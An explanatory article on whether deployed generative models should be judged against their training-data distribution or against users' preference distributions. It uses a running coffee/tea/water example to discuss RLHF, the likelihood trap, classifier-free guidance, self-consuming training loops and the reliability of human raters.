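# User preferences and training data as standards for judging deployed generative models

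## The distributions being compared

A generative model, such as a chatbot, is a computer program that produces new text, images or other material in reply to a request. Developers build one by fitting it to an enormous collection of things that people wrote, drew or clicked. One way to judge the model is by how closely it reproduces that collection, and another is by how well its answers fit what its users want. These standards can conflict, because the people who produced the data were mostly not trying to help the people who now use the model. Each standard is a distribution, meaning a list of possible answers with a share or probability for each.

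In an example invented to illustrate the formulas, users ask a chatbot to "Suggest a drink", and it has only three possible answers. In the training data, 60% of the answers are coffee, 30% are tea and 10% are water. Given a choice of all three, 40% of users would pick coffee, 40% tea and 20% water. A model that copied its training data would suggest coffee 60% of the time, although only 40% of users prefer it, and 20 of every 100 answers would have to change for the shares to match users' preferences.

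### How a model gives each answer a probability

The model behind a chatbot works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on tuning language models, gives for any sequence of tokens. With a prompt x (the user's request) in front of an answer y of T tokens, it reads:

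$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose the chatbot starts its reply with "Try" half the time and "Have" the other half, and after either word the next token is "tea" with probability 0.3. Then "Try tea" and "Have tea" each have probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and the total probability that the answer is tea is 0.30.

That last step requires someone to decide which wordings count as the same answer, which is trivial for drinks but not for stories. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, asked 22 people whether pairs of responses to a prompt differed meaningfully. The raters agreed 99% of the time on questions with one correct answer and 74% of the time on creative writing. The study was small, but it suggests that "the distribution over answers" becomes less well defined as the answers get longer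 and freer.

### Imitation first, then people's judgements

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, teaches the model to imitate human text. Developers run the model over this text and adjust its parameters to raise the probability it gives to the token that came next. The loss on each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the person wrote, and training lowers the average loss.

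The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the shares in the data. For the drinks, a model that answers 60/30/10 has an average loss of 0.898 (with natural logarithms), while one that answers in the users' proportions, 40/40/20, has a higher loss of 0.986. So pretraining that works as intended pushes the chatbot away from what its users would choose.

A model that has only been pretrained is also poor at conversation. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then went on to a gambling-law deadline and an international convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which had been trained further, replied with Bush's name and dates in office and stopped. Part of the difference comes from instruction tuning, which also trains a model by imitation, but on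 curated questions and answers.

Developers then collect judgements, usually by showing a person two answers to the same prompt and having them mark the better one. They use many of these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, so that the answers people chose score higher than the ones they passed over. The chatbot then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert points out that RLHF is now only one part of what happens after pretraining. Developers also reward answers that a program can verify, which helps with mathematics but does little for questions such as which drink to choose.

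A reward model only approximates people's judgement, and a chatbot trained too hard to maximise its score can end up repeating itself, switching languages or producing nonsense. Developers therefore subtract a KL (Kullback-Leibler) penalty from the score. The penalty grows as the chatbot's distribution of answers moves away from that of a reference model, usually a copy saved before this stage of training. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 include it. If the reference model splits its answers 60/30/10, the penalty pulls the tuned chatbot back towards that split, so the training data still influence the answers after the chatbot has been tuned to people's preferences. The strength of that influence depends on the size of the penalty relative to the scores.

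### Data, output and preference distributions

The three distributions are all conditional on a prompt, so the shares for "Suggest a drink" differ from the shares for "Suggest a drink for a marathon runner."

For a given prompt, the data distribution is how often each kind of answer occurs in a model's training data. In the example it is 60/30/10.

The output distribution is how often the deployed model gives each kind of answer, under the settings users actually get. Most systems have a "temperature" setting, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the program draws a token, without changing the model's internal numbers. At a temperature of 1, the chatbot that copied its data answers 60/30/10. At 0.5, if each drink is a single token, it answers roughly 78/20/2. At zero, it answers coffee every time.

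For the same reason, grading a fixed set of answers cannot replace collecting the model's own. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) formally separates the two procedures and shows that their results can differ when the fixed answers come from a different distribution than the model's replies. For example, a chatbot that never suggests tea could still rate "tea" and "coffee" equally good when a tester supplies both.

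The preference distribution is how a stated population's preferences are spread over the possible answers to a prompt. Matching it is a goal that Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call distributional pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the goal as

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

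where M is the model, H stands for humans, x is the question, y an answer and g the group of people in question. It's easy to drop the g, and without it there is no definite quantity for the model to match. Sorensen and colleagues raise the difficulty themselves: for a general system like ChatGPT, who is the target? They add that for many open-ended questions it is unclear whether anyone has data on how often people would give each response.

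### Whose preferences, on which prompts, and when

Suppose half of the drink chatbot's users are young and half are old. Young users' first choices are coffee 70%, tea 20% and water 10%; old users' are coffee 10%, tea 60% and water 30%. The average is the same 40/40/20 as before. If young users grow to three quarters of the total, the average becomes 55/30/15, and a model that copied its data is off by 5 answers in 100 instead of 20, even though neither the model nor anyone's taste in drinks has changed. An assessor who cares about everyone who might use the chatbot, rather than only its current users, might need different weights again. A claim about what users prefer therefore has to specify the target population.

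An average can also hide errors that cancel. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two equal groups, one of which prefers option A with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. A model that swaps the two probabilities still matches the overall 50/50 split but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. They present this as a mathematical possibility and do not claim to have found it in a real system. Splitting the population into smaller groups guards against hidden errors of this kind, but each group then has fewer respondents, which makes the estimates less reliable.

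A comparison also has to specify its mix of prompts. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats prompts as draws from a distribution of their own, and any overall figure for a model averages over that distribution. Suppose the chatbot is off by 20 answers in 100 on "Suggest a drink" and matches its users perfectly on everything else. Its average error is 18 in 100 if drinks are 90% of the traffic, but only 2 in 100 if they are 10%. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) accordingly recommends sampling both the people and the material from those the product will encounter in use. It says this works best when researchers already know their user base, but for a new product they often don't.

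Assessors most easily forget to state when a preference was judged. Someone who wants coffee at eight in the morning may want water at ten at night. The same person may like a suggestion on reading it and regret it an hour later. Lambert notes that preferences drift with experience, that how options are displayed on screen influences the choice, and that people who label many examples in a row may shift as they go. I don't think any moment is neutral, so an assessor has to pick one and report it.

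### Two meanings of "preference distribution"

Even with the population, prompts and moment fixed, the phrase has two meanings. It can mean first-choice shares, the fraction of the population that would pick each answer if all were on offer. It can also mean the implicit preference distribution used in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023). Researchers infer this distribution over answers from comparisons, assuming that people choose between two answers in proportion to the values the distribution gives them.

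If that assumption held exactly, and held for three options as well as for two, the implicit distribution and the first-choice shares would coincide. With real disagreement between people they can come apart. Give the drink users full rankings for a moment:

- 40% rank coffee first, then tea, then water.
- 40% rank tea first, then water, then coffee.
- 20% rank water first, then tea, then coffee.

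The first-choice shares are still 40% coffee, 40% tea and 20% water. Based on those shares, coffee should beat water in 67% of comparisons (40 out of 60), but it wins only 40% because everyone who ranks tea first prefers water to coffee. Tea does well in comparisons because nobody ranks it last. If each pair of drinks comes up equally often, the implicit distribution that best fits the results is about 23% coffee, 54% tea and 23% water. A model that matched either distribution would miss the other by a wide margin, even though both describe the same people.

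The literature doesn't keep these meanings apart. Dumoulin and colleagues also use "observed preference distribution" for the outcomes of comparisons between two answers. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) uses "human preference distributions" in its subtitle for the shares of a population that hold each opinion. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* defines human preferences as the probability that one response in a pair beats the other. When the phrase isn't defined, it helps to check whether the probabilities add up to one across all the answers or only across a pair, and whether they come from counting people's picks or from fitting a model to comparisons.

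### Which prompts call for which standard

Users' preferences are the right standard for some prompts but not others. Jain and colleagues sort requests into eight types by the kind of variety a user would want, but three broader categories are enough here.

Some prompts have one correct answer, such as "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?", an example from Sorensen and colleagues. They count an answer as correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would agree with it. A wrong answer would be no better if a third of web pages gave it or a fifth of users hoped to hear it. Preferences still matter for presentation, such as the length of an explanation or the method used in a worked solution.

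Other prompts are matters of taste, such as "Suggest a drink" and "What is a good Mother's day gift?", another of Jain and colleagues' examples. For these prompts, it is sensible to measure against the preference distribution, and the data distribution is not a standard in its own right. The 60% share of coffee among the training answers is at most weak evidence of what today's users want.

The chatbot doesn't necessarily have to offer drinks in proportion to how many users prefer each one. A reply that lists all three covers everyone's favourite, and Wu and Bodhwani stress that covering the range of views differs from matching how common each one is. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a model that answers proportionally will often repeat a popular opinion even when it is harmful, and that randomness is unwelcome where a model's behaviour needs tight control. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs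 and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) also finds plenty of work auditing misalignment but few papers that try to align a model's output distribution with a distribution of human values.

Users may also ask the chatbot to reproduce real-world frequencies. For example, a researcher piloting a survey might ask it a thousand times to answer as a randomly chosen office worker ordering a drink. The researcher wants to know how often office workers order each drink, so the natural standard is a record of how often things happen, not the preferences of the chatbot's own users. This is the only kind of request for which the data distribution is arguably the target in itself.

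Even then the claim depends on the data being representative. If the 60% for coffee came largely from coffee enthusiasts' forums, a model that reproduced it faithfully would give the researcher a false picture of the office. Sorensen and colleagues suggest training on more data from the population in question, since imitation training reproduces whatever population supplied the text. The mismatch between the data and the right distribution is clearer when a model is asked to roll an imaginary die, because each face should come up one sixth of the time, even though people may write one number more often than the others.

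## Why training data do not show what users want

Even everything people have ever published would be a poor guide to what chatbot users want, because it includes only what people chose to write. A coffee enthusiast may post about espresso every week, while hardly anyone posts about a glass of water. In the drink example, this difference alone could reduce water to 10% of the training answers even though 20% of users would pick it first.

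Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, give a similar example from conversation. People often say "I don't know", usually reasonably, but a chatbot that said it on every turn would be a poor conversationalist. This is an illustration, not a measurement, and the text alone could hardly provide one, because it omits readers who wanted something else and wrote nothing. Zhang and colleagues describe imitation as a proxy that developers use because asking people to judge everything during training would cost too much.

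### Common errors in the data

Imitation also reproduces popular mistakes. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defines an imitative falsehood as a false answer that has high likelihood on the training distribution. A model may repeat a superstition because it has learned its data well, so better imitation could make the problem worse. By contrast, more training on the same kind of data should help with multiplication errors, which come from learning the data badly.

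To test this, researchers wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. The best model they tested, the largest version of GPT-3, answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 explained what a mirror is, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. In another family of models, the largest was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Larger models did better on similarly worded questions that didn't involve misconceptions, so the wording probably doesn't explain the decline. The 58% isn't a typical rate of truthfulness, however, because the researchers discarded many questions that GPT-3 consistently got right.

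The problem has shrunk since then. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 post by the benchmark's creators, reports that the most capable models now often score highest, and that the strongest one tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human level. Models that have only been pretrained score well below chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that later training accounts for much of the improvement. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) likewise says that RLHF and related methods have reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But the post also finds that scores now seem to rise with size even among pretrained-only models, which the simple imitation explanation does not predict.

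High scores on this benchmark are also hard to interpret. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that used only six surface features of each answer, such as its length and number of negations. Without being given the questions, it distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this is to be expected, since the correct answer to a question about a myth is often a denial, but a model could learn the same pattern without knowing the facts. Namjoo and colleagues released a subset of 476 questions on which the six features are almost useless.

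Lesser-known errors may be more likely to persist. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) tested people and language models on statements about autism. The models got 44.8% wrong, compared with 36.2% for the people. The models did better on widely debunked myths, such as the claim that screen use causes autism. This would be expected if models repeat corrections that are common in their training data and otherwise repeat the errors, but the study did not trace any answers back to training text. About a fifth of the participants were close to someone with autism, so the group may have known more than the general public.

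Kalai and colleagues show that a model pretrained on error-free text would still make errors, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern it could learn. They expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once. A false answer therefore does not show that the model copied someone's mistake.

### Probable text and good text

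Even if the training data contained no errors and the model had learned them well, the text it gives the highest probability would not necessarily be the text people would rate highest.

Zhang and colleagues tested that assumption by having 146 crowdworkers rate sentences that ranged from very improbable to very probable under GPT-2, an early language model. Ratings rose with probability up to a log-probability of about -58 and then fell, a pattern they call the likelihood trap. For example, one continuation of a sports report, at -74, read like ordinary journalism, while a more probable one, at -14, soon went back to repeating the prompt. Holtzman and colleagues had reported in 2019 that the most probable text degenerates into extreme repetition.

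*On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) offers the explanation that human-like text tends to have about the average level of surprise for the model, rather than the lowest possible. Suppose the drink chatbot writes a ten-day diary, drawing each day's drink independently from its 60/30/10 split. The most probable diary is ten coffees, but the chatbot would write it only 0.6% of the time. Each particular mixed diary is less probable, but there are so many that nearly every diary it writes is mixed.

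The trap therefore matters most when a program searches for the most probable text instead of drawing at random. Fewer than 0.5% of the samples in Zhang and colleagues' experiment lay beyond the turning point. Beam search, which keeps several promising continuations and looks for the most probable one overall, pushes output toward that region. In human ratings that *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) analyses, beam search output averaged 2.00 on a five-point scale, the lowest of the methods compared, while text by people averaged 3.26.

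Neither result gives a turning point for today's chatbots. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) points out that developers tune these models to produce only text that a reward model scores highly, and that it isn't obvious in advance how this changes the relation between probability and quality. Zhang and colleagues also did not investigate whether the trap comes from oddities in the data or flaws in the model. The results show only that probability was a fair guide to quality across most of the range but failed at the highest probabilities.

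### Guidance in image generators

Developers of image generators depart from the data on purpose. Many of these generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image over many small steps. Classifier-free guidance changes those steps so that the image fits the prompt more strongly:

1. In training, developers add noise to captioned images and teach the network to predict the noise. They leave out some of the captions, so the network also learns to make predictions without one.
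2. To generate an image, the program starts from noise and runs the network twice, once with the user's prompt and once without.
3. It takes the difference between the two predictions, multiplies it by a guidance weight s, and adds the result to the prediction made without the prompt.
4. It uses this combined prediction to remove a little noise, then repeats from step 2 with the cleaner image.

With ε for predicted noise, step 3 is

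$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{no prompt}} + s\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{no prompt}})$$

A weight of 1 gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt. A larger weight exaggerates whatever distinguishes images with that caption from images in general. Roughly, the probability of an image y for a prompt x becomes proportional to

$$P(y \mid x)\left(\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)}\right)^{s-1}$$

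Suppose a generator draws coffee 60% of the time, tea 30% and water 10% when the prompt is "a breakfast drink", and 20%, 40% and 40% with no prompt. At a weight of 2, this formula gives about 88% coffee, 11% tea and 1% water. Coffee gains because the prompt made it three times as likely. The actual procedure only approximates this arithmetic, but it shifts the output in the same direction.

Early versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, typically ran with a guidance weight of about 7.5, even though guidance requires running the network twice at every step. Developers would have little reason to run it twice if users liked the unguided images as much. This is indirect evidence of what users prefer, since default settings also reflect developers' own tastes.

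A common score for image generators, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), can get worse as guidance increases. To compute it, researchers pass real and generated images through an image-recognition network and record the resulting features. They then compare the averages and spreads of those features in the two sets. For a single feature with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the score is

$$\text{FID} = (\mu_{\text{real}} - \mu_{\text{gen}})^2 + (\sigma_{\text{real}} - \sigma_{\text{gen}})^2$$

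Suppose the feature is sharpness, and real photographs have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Unguided images with the same mean and standard deviation get a perfect FID of 0. Guided images with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1 get (7 − 5)² + (1 − 2)² = 5. If users like sharp pictures, they will prefer the guided set, but FID penalises it for being sharper and for varying less. A little guidance can improve FID when the unguided images are worse than real ones, but after that, any departure from real images worsens the score, whether or not people like it.

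FID's penalty for lost variety is sometimes justified. Someone who asks for one picture of a drink may never notice that the generator almost always draws coffee, but someone who asks for twenty probably will.

### What a short prompt leaves out

"Suggest a drink" doesn't mention the time of day, the weather or whether the user likes caffeine. A model that imitates its data averages over whatever circumstances the data contain. If z stands for the missing details, then

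$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, z)$$

The first factor inside the sum is how common each set of circumstances is. It can differ between the data and the users even if their tastes are identical. Suppose the only missing detail is the time of day:

| Time of day | Coffee | Tea | Water | Share of training answers | Share of users' requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 70% | 25% | 5% | 80% | 40% |
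| Evening | 20% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 60% |

Weighting by the training shares gives 60/30/10, the data distribution from the running example. Weighting by the users' shares gives 40/40/20, their first-choice shares. The whole gap of 20 answers in 100 comes from the different mix of mornings and evenings, and users' tastes need not differ from those in the data at either time. If the chatbot always gives its most probable answer, it offers coffee to everyone, including the evening users, only a fifth of whom would pick it. The chatbot could fix this by asking what time it is, but more training to imitate the same drink suggestions would not help.

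Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) note in *MedRedFlag* that people seeking medical advice often give incomplete context. They collected 1,103 patient questions from a Reddit forum where clinicians had corrected an assumption in the question instead of answering it as asked. When patients had given too little information for a prediction, the clinicians often asked for more. This supports the claim that prompts are incomplete. However, the study tested how models handle false assumptions rather than missing details, so it doesn't show how often models assume the most common case when details are missing.

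### Real images as a source of guidance

The case for using training data as the standard is stronger in image generation. Chen, Deng and colleagues argue in *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (ICML 2026) that the usual preference records, comparisons between two generated images, are limited by the quality of those images. If both have mangled details, the comparison identifies the less bad one but gives the model no example of a good one. Real photographs could provide that example.

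The method needs no new human comparisons. It starts with professional photographs, finds the most noticeable region of each, and has an image model redraw that region, which usually makes it worse. The photograph serves as the preferred image and the altered copy as the rejected one. The first stage of training raises the likelihood of real photographs relative to the model's own output, and the second applies ordinary preference tuning to the pairs.

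Tuning with 512 such pairs raised Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 5.98 to 7.33 on HPSv3, an automated score meant to approximate human preference. Tuning on 851,000 pairs that people had labelled raised it to only 6.80. Results were similar for a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and 18 participants who compared images for 60 prompts preferred the version tuned on photographs to the alternatives. On the older model, each stage alone raised the score less than both together, with the first reaching 6.83 and the second 6.11.

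These results are impressive for so few pairs, but the photographs were far from a random sample of the data. They came from photography platforms, passed an aesthetic filter, and made the final 512 because PickScore, a model trained on people's choices between images, rated them highly. Human preferences therefore influenced the method through the selection of images, even though nobody labelled the pairs. PickScore was also one of the six measures in the evaluation.

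Chen and colleagues' own comparison supports the same conclusion. When they replaced the photographs with popular AI-generated images from Civitai, a site where users share such work, the tuned model scored higher on all six measures. Using real images was evidently not the most important factor, at least for these automated scores. The experiment is good evidence for training on a small set of well-chosen examples, but weak evidence that the data distribution as a whole shows what people want.

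### When users' favourites become training data

Popular AI images also end up in training sets, which gradually changes what the data record. The image generator Midjourney shows a user four images for each prompt, and the user can request a larger version of a favourite. The JourneyDB dataset contains only images that users enlarged this way. A model trained on JourneyDB learns from images that earlier models generated and users selected.

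Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse what happens when this process repeats. In each round, the current model produces a candidate set, a person picks one item, and the next model trains on the picks. The person picks item y with probability proportional to e raised to its reward r(y), where the reward is a number for how much people like it. With a very large candidate set, the next model's distribution is

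$$p_{t+1}(y) = \frac{p_t(y)\, e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} p_t(y')\, e^{r(y')}}$$

After t rounds, the result is the same as RLHF with a KL penalty of weight 1/t, so the original data restrain the model less and less.

In the drinks example, suppose users choose coffee, tea and water in the ratio 2:2:1, so that their first-choice shares and their implicit preference distribution are both 40/40/20. The chatbot starts at 60/30/10. After one round it answers about 63% coffee, 32% tea and 5% water, so water has become rarer although users wanted more of it. Each round halves water's share relative to the other drinks, so the split approaches 67/33/0. Coffee remains twice as common as tea, although users like them equally, because the original data had that ratio and the loop does not correct it. The loop favours the highest-rated answers instead of reproducing the preference distribution.

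Ferbach and colleagues prove that the process converges to the top-rated outputs, in the proportions the first model gave them, under these assumptions:

- A single reward, which never changes, describes the taste of everyone who picks.
- People choose from independent samples of the current model, following the rule above.
- Each new model trains only on the picks and reproduces their distribution exactly.
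- The reward has an upper limit, and the first model already gives the top-rated outputs some probability.

The third assumption is the furthest from current practice, since training sets still contain plenty of human-made material. Ferbach and colleagues show that when training includes real data, the average reward still rises above its starting value. They also prove a limit on how far the model drifts from the real data, but only if the share of curated output is small enough. For a choice among four images, that share must be less than a quarter of the training data. Above that, the model might stay close to the real data, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

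They also ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, using an image classifier's scores in place of human preferences. Each round, the model produced 50,000 images, and 2,500 were kept based on those scores. When aeroplanes earned a higher reward, the model's output collapsed towards aeroplanes within ten rounds. When the reward depended only on the classifier's confidence, some classes still crowded out others because they were easier for the classifier to recognise. Mixing in real images kept the classes roughly balanced while the average reward still rose.

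Later work relaxes the assumptions that curators choose honestly and that their preferences stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) considers curators who deliberately pick misleading examples, and finds that adding a limited amount of real data does not defend against them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets people's preferences change along with the model, and lists preference drift and collapsing diversity among the risks. If users come to like what models keep showing them, the gap between output and preferences could shrink even if the model serves their original tastes no better.

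## Why recorded judgements can misstate users' preferences

Developers collect comparisons and ratings to fill gaps in the training data, but these preference records have gaps too. If a chatbot's developer asks 1,000 people to compare drink suggestions, the results show what those people chose that day, under the developer's instructions. The chatbot's users may be different people with different questions, and the same 1,000 people might choose differently a week later.

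### Who the raters are

Many researchers recruit raters through crowdwork sites such as Prolific, where people do short tasks for pay. Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues (2025), in *Attention to Non-Adopters*, report that fewer than 5% of the 500 US participants they recruited there in September 2025 had never used a chat model. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, reported in June 2025 that 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT. The first figure covers every chat model and the second covers only ChatGPT, but that difference could hardly explain such a large gap.

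Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 44% of US adults used ChatGPT in February 2026, up from 34% in 2025, although Pew had changed the wording of its question. ChatGPT use ranged from 61% of adults under 30 to 19% of those aged 65 and over. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports that 49% of adults used a chatbot of any kind. About half of adults therefore did not use one, roughly ten times the share of non-users in the Prolific sample.

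Suppose 40% of the drink chatbot's present users would choose coffee, 40% tea and 20% water, while 20% of non-users would choose coffee, 40% tea and 40% water. In a population split evenly between the two groups, 30% would choose coffee, 40% tea and 30% water. A panel of raters with only 5% non-users would give 39% coffee, 40% tea and 21% water, almost the same as a panel of users alone. Zhou and colleagues suggest giving non-users' judgements more weight, but this only helps if the panel includes enough non-users.

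Their own evidence about non-adopters comes from 23 interviews and a Prolific survey of 230 people, 136 of them non-adopters. They counted people who used chat models once every couple of months as non-adopters, and people who used them at least a few times a week as adopters. When participants chose their three most important tasks, non-adopters were more than four times as likely as adopters to include physical tasks and 60% more likely to include caregiving. Adopters more often chose creative work, reading and writing, and navigating technology. Over half the interviewees mentioned domestic work, such as coordinating a family's schedules. Others wanted help tailored to their circumstances with insurance, immigration or pensions.

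These differences mostly concern the mix of prompts. They don't show that non-adopters would prefer different answers to the same prompt. Zhou and colleagues do give one reason to expect that they would, which is that long replies can be an obstacle for people who speak English as a second language. The survey also can't represent people who never do online tasks, because its non-adopters came from Prolific.

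Whether non-users belong in the target population depends on the claim. A company that wants to know how well its chatbot serves present customers should exclude them, but a government office that plans to replace its telephone line with the chatbot should include them, because people who have avoided it until now will have to use it. The choice is harder for a company that hopes to attract new users. Zhou and colleagues, following earlier research on technology, distinguish people who choose not to use a chatbot from people who would like to but face obstacles. Many of their interviewees were in the latter group, including one whose sister had promised to teach her but never did. The company should count such people, but it has less reason to count someone who has tried the product and firmly decided against it.

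Even raters who use chatbots every day usually judge answers to other people's questions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants instead compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. For each question, one answer drew on stored information about the participant and the other did not. With ordinary instructions to use that information where relevant, participants preferred the personalised answer 39% of the time and the other 42% of the time, and the rest were ties. Existing reward models chose personalised answers much more often than participants did. When participants had a clear preference, these models predicted it only 59% of the time on average. Part of the shortfall may come from giving the models personal information they were not built to handle, but the result is a reason not to assume that other people's judgements will transfer to a user's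 own questions.

### Ratings without a settled preference

A rater has to choose an answer even when they have no preference. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether a judgement reflects a preference before deciding how to combine it with others. They draw on six decades of survey research, beginning with Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave close to random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

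They sort judgements into four kinds:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to complete the task.
- A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. It may be sincere, but it can change with the wording.
- A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the process, such as a rater misunderstanding the task.
- A genuine preference stays fairly stable over time and across wordings, and predicts what the person actually chooses.

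All four could occur in the drink example. Someone who drinks neither coffee nor tea might pick between them at random. Someone else might pick coffee when the question mentions breakfast and tea when it mentions the afternoon. A third person might click the wrong button, and a fourth might always want tea.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how common unstable judgements are in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers. In PluriHarms, they rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The researchers looked for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 20% of the 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of the 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

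The PluriHarms figure is probably too high, because it includes pairs in which one prompt really was more harmful than the other. In a separate analysis of 281 comparisons between prompts that meant the same thing, 71% of the scores differed by no more than 15 points and 17% differed by more than 30. One rater scored a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

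PRISM also contained 44 cases in which a rater gave inconsistent scores to identical answers to the same prompt. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, largely according to whether the content gave people anything to have a view about. The 57% doesn't apply to PRISM ratings as a whole, because the researchers had already excluded every case in which the scores were close. They also inferred raters' states of mind without asking them.

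The researchers gave each PluriHarms rater an inconsistency ratio, which is higher for people who judge harm less consistently across prompts on the same theme. The half of raters with lower ratios rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

The analysis does not establish that the remaining raters were right. A person who rates almost everything as very harmful is unlikely to give inconsistent ratings, so filtering for consistency could also select for strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models. They also say that many comparisons probably reflect stable preferences, especially those between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one.

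### Whether disagreement is only noise

Some disagreement certainly comes from random mistakes, and a developer could argue that enough judgements will average these out. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* classes lapses of attention, unclear instructions and administrative errors as noise, and disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experiences as signal. But noise and signal look the same when each person judges a pair only once.

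Asking the same people again can separate them. Suppose half of a group choose coffee over tea. If everyone is tossing a mental coin, only 50% will repeat their choice later, but if everyone has a fixed favourite, all of them will. Now suppose 68% repeat it. If a share s of people have fixed favourites and the rest choose at random, then

$$s + \frac{1-s}{2} = 0.68$$

which gives s = 0.36. On this simple model, a little over a third of the group have firm tastes and the rest are guessing, so neither "all noise" nor "all taste" describes them.

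Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* came back after three days and, between them, judged 75 of the same pairs of answers again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. They repeated 74% of the choices they had originally rated "much better" and 59% of those they had rated "slightly better". The 59% comes from only 29 comparisons, so it is hard to distinguish from chance. Each participant judged different questions, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement between people reflected real differences in preference. It does suggest that a dataset that counts "slightly better" and "much better" as equal votes gives near-guesses the same weight as firm opinions.

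*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) followed how raters read pairs of answers and found a similar sign of indecision. Raters who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice disagreed with other raters more often. Raters seem to be more consistent when the question is more descriptive. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports high stability when people rated how similar two answers were and later saw the same pair in reverse order.

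Researchers can also repeat questions when collecting preferences, to measure how stable each person's answers are. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which asks people what a household robot should do, repeats 20 of its 1,800 scenarios. It gives more weight in its overall results to participants with more stable answers, and treats differences between participants as real differences in preference. This is a sensible way to reduce noise if stability is unrelated to what people prefer. In PluriHarms, though, the less consistent raters also gave lower harm ratings, so the same weighting would have reduced the influence of people who saw less harm.

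### Shifts that don't average out

Collecting more judgements removes random errors but leaves any error that pushes in one direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply this to raters who work under sustained stress. Let p₀ be the probability that a rater in an ordinary state prefers one answer to another. A fraction f of the judgements come from raters in a different state, which changes the probability by δ. The average across all judgements is

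$$\bar{p} = (1-f)\,p_0 + f\,(p_0 + \delta) = p_0 + f\delta$$

Suppose rested raters choose coffee over tea 50% of the time, exhausted raters choose it 65% of the time, and exhausted raters supply a fifth of the judgements. Then δ = 0.15 and f = 0.2, so coffee wins 53% of the recorded judgements on average. The typical random error is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 independent judgements and about 0.16 points with 100,000. The larger sample gives a more precise result, but that precision is misleading because the result is still about 3 points above the rested raters' rate.

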